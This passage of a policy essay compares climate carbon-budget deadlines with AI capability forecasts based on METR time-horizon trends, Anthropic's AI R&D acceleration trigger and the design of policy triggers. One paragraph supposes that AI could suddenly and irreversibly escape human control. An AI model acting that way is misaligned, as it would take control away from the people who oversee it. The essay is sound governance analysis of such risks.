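For the AI formula, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human task times could change the measured horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The shortest doubling time, 104 days, is the lower end of an interval in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the longest, 196 days, is METR's long-run figure. The last row uses Naam's (2026) finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons based on METR's tests were 33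 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work.

| Input changed | Range tried | Earliest date | Latest date | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate: yearly emissions | 39 to 45 billion tonnes | Late 2028 | Spring 2029 | 5 months |
| Climate: chance of staying within the limit | 50% to 83% | September 2026 | Early 2029 | 2.4 years |
| Climate: estimate of past warming | 250 billion tonnes either way | Early 2023 | Early 2035 | 12 years |
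| Climate: temperature limit | 1.5 to 2 °C | Early 2029 | About 2055 | 26 years |
| AI: current time horizon | 17 to 92 hours | March 2028 | December 2028 | 9 months |
| AI: doubling time | 104 to 196 days | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 | 17 months |
| AI: length of task that counts as dangerous | One working month to ten working years | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 | 2 years |
| AI: kind of task that counts | METR's tests or OpenAI's own work | Summer 2028 | Early 2030 | 18 months |

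For climate, the choice of temperature limit matters most by far. Each extra tenth of a degree adds more than five years to the date. The 2055 date is probably somewhat late, because other gases would cause more warming by then, but allowing for them would not change the ranking.

The chosen probability has a smaller effect than the uncertainty about past warming, although the accepted risk moved the latest start by up to 18 years in the study by Aengenheyster and colleagues. The effect is smaller mostly because so little of the 1.5 °C budget remains. Scientists are unsure how much warming each further tonne will cause, but this matters less when few tonnes are left to emit, whereas measurement errors in past warming don't shrink in the same way.

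For AI, the date depends most on what level of ability counts as dangerous, defined by the length and kind of task a model can do. The date is mid-2027 if the threshold is a month of tidy software work, and early 2031 if it is ten years of the messier work inside an AI company. Uncertainty about the doubling time matters second most, affecting the date almost as much as task length or kind of task does alone.

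The formula also makes the AI dates look more certain than they are. Its results all fall within a few years of one another, while Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred. The formula assumes that the trend will continue and that the chosen task length marks a danger, and most of Ord's uncertainty is about assumptions like these. Unlike the carbon budget, the formula doesn't include a probability, so the single date it gives can't reflect how much risk is tolerated.

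Still, the trend has passed one test. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026. At the post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, it would have reached a working week by about the end of September, and at the long-run doubling time, by January 2027. METR reported a horizon of about a working week in November. The comparison is slightly loose because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but a forecast based on the faster trend would have been close.

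### Why the AI date is harder to defend

Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, and physicists understand why. AI researchers have no such law. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an empirical reason for using an exponential curve. The curve fitted results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. METR decided against a curve that levels off because it had seen no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data would have produced very different estimates of the ceiling.

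Temperature also has a better scale than AI capability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, but no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test how well the time people take on a task reflects its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling of human time, which gives some support for applying the formula to longer tasks.

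AI researchers also keep running out of tasks hard enough to test AI models. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR added longer tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still concluded that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models were also much weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

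Climate scientists have had decades to check one another's estimates, while METR published its first time-horizon results in March 2025. Despite this scrutiny, the best estimate of when warming will reach 1.5 °C has moved about ten years earlier since 2018, though climate scientists can explain why.

AI forecasts can change a lot in weeks, and forecasters do not always know why they were wrong. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%. They looked for the error in the model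 but reached no firm conclusion.

Kokotajlo, one of the co-authors, had moved his forecasts later after *AI 2027*, and the new estimate moved them earlier again. In August he gave an even chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. All the co-authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028, while Kokotajlo's median for this had been 2030. Their methods give different dates even for the same level of ability, ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028 for AI that replaces researchers. METR and Anthropic researchers are very unsure how to interpret the underlying evidence, so this forecast could easily move again.

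The possible harms also develop differently. Each tenth of a degree makes the effects of climate change somewhat worse, and if warming passes the limit, people can still try to bring the temperature back down. According to the 2023 essay, most harm from AI is likely to grow gradually too, as models cause more spam, crime and unemployment, but AI could also reach a point where it escapes human control, which might happen suddenly and be impossible to reverse. Nobody knows where that point is. If it exists, a government should accept a much smaller chance of being late than it would for 1.5 °C, and so choose an earlier date. But governments would face the same uncertainty as Barrett and Dannenberg's students, who failed to cooperate when they didn't know where the threshold was.

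The climate campaigner's objection to imaginary thresholds is less convincing for AI. Scientists had good evidence that most climate damage does not suddenly begin at 1.5 °C. Researchers still disagree about whether there is a point at which most of the harm from AI would suddenly begin, and the climate case is not a good reason to assume either answer.

### Who controls the clock

People warned about either danger can change when it arrives. Steady emissions cuts make the carbon budget last longer, and AI companies can decide how much computing power to use and when to train new models.

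Nardo's limit would allow computing power to grow at about a third of its recent rate, measured in orders of magnitude. If the growth rate of time horizons also fell to a third, their doubling time would rise from 3.6 to 10.8 months, and models would reach a time horizon of one working year at the end of 2031 instead of in summer 2028. That delay of almost three and a half years is larger than the change in any AI row of the table. Time horizons may not slow that much, because better training methods could continue to improve models without more computing power, but the example shows how much a forecast depends on what companies choose to do.

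If a forecast date passes without incident, that does not prove the warning was mistaken. Lifland and colleagues say that their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies slow down because of the forecast and nothing happens in 2027, critics will say it failed, and nobody will be able to show what would have happened otherwise. Climate scientists handle this problem better because they publish projections for several levels of emissions, while few AI forecasters publish a second date for the case where people act on the warning.

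AI can also speed up its own development more than warming speeds itself up. Thawing permafrost releases extra carbon as the planet warms, but Forster and colleagues subtract only about 7 billion tonnes for effects of this kind, roughly 5% of the remaining budget. An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times would be a much larger effect. If progress has sped up that much, people who want to slow it have less time to agree on how, and a plan based on last year's trend will be late.

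### Triggers also need forecasts

Nobody knows the year, so some proposals use a trigger instead. Allen proposed one for American emissions, and Norway, Finland and other countries suggested one for AI.

Anthropic's main safety policy has such a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that either of two conditions is enough to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling for this condition to apply.

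On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

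Anthropic had good reasons to include expectations. It said that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", since a test result shows how fast research was going when the company built the model. In a filing eight days earlier, it had admitted that it noticed a significant past acceleration only afterwards. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which saw the full version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. With an estimate so close to two, a company that waited for a clear measurement would have spent months arguing over whether the acceleration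 had reached that level.

But a trigger that includes expectations is partly a forecast, and it raises the same questions as a target year. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Nor did it state how likely a doubling had to be to count as expected. A 10% standard could set off the trigger many months before a 50% standard would. Most target dates also omit the chance that is being tolerated.

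According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping other developers. That may be a legitimate reason for secrecy, but the public then has to take the company's word for when its safety threshold applies.

Even a trigger that depends only on measurements requires a forecast, because it must go off early enough for the remedy to work. Suppose a model with a time horizon of one working year would be dangerous and governments need two years to respond. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about a hundredfold in two years, so the trigger has to be set at 20 hours. Models have already passed that. If horizons double every 196 days, they grow only 13-fold, and a trigger of about 150 hours would be enough.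 No model has reached that level in METR's results so far. Two governments could therefore agree on the danger and the lead time but disagree about whether the trigger should already have gone off. The problem is much smaller at Southend, because the sea rises only a few centimetres in the time it takes to plan a wall.

Unlike a target year, a trigger also depends on someone to announce that its condition has been met. A company may have commercial reasons to delay the announcement or interpret the condition narrowly. Anthropic did announce that its threshold had been met, but Zinner found the news only in the securities filing, not in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The consequences were also unclear. Anthropic said it was still evaluating them, and its policy includes stronger industry-wide recommendations that the company will not commit to following alone. Anthropic can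 also change the policy, and its published list of versions shows that three new ones took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

Fixed dates can make triggers more reliable by requiring someone to check them. The parties to the Montreal Protocol must review the evidence at least every four years, even if nobody thinks a change is needed. An AI agreement could similarly set dates for independent measurements and base companies' obligations on the results. The checks would have to be much more frequent, though, because at the current doubling time, horizons would grow about tenfold in one year and about 10,000-fold in four.
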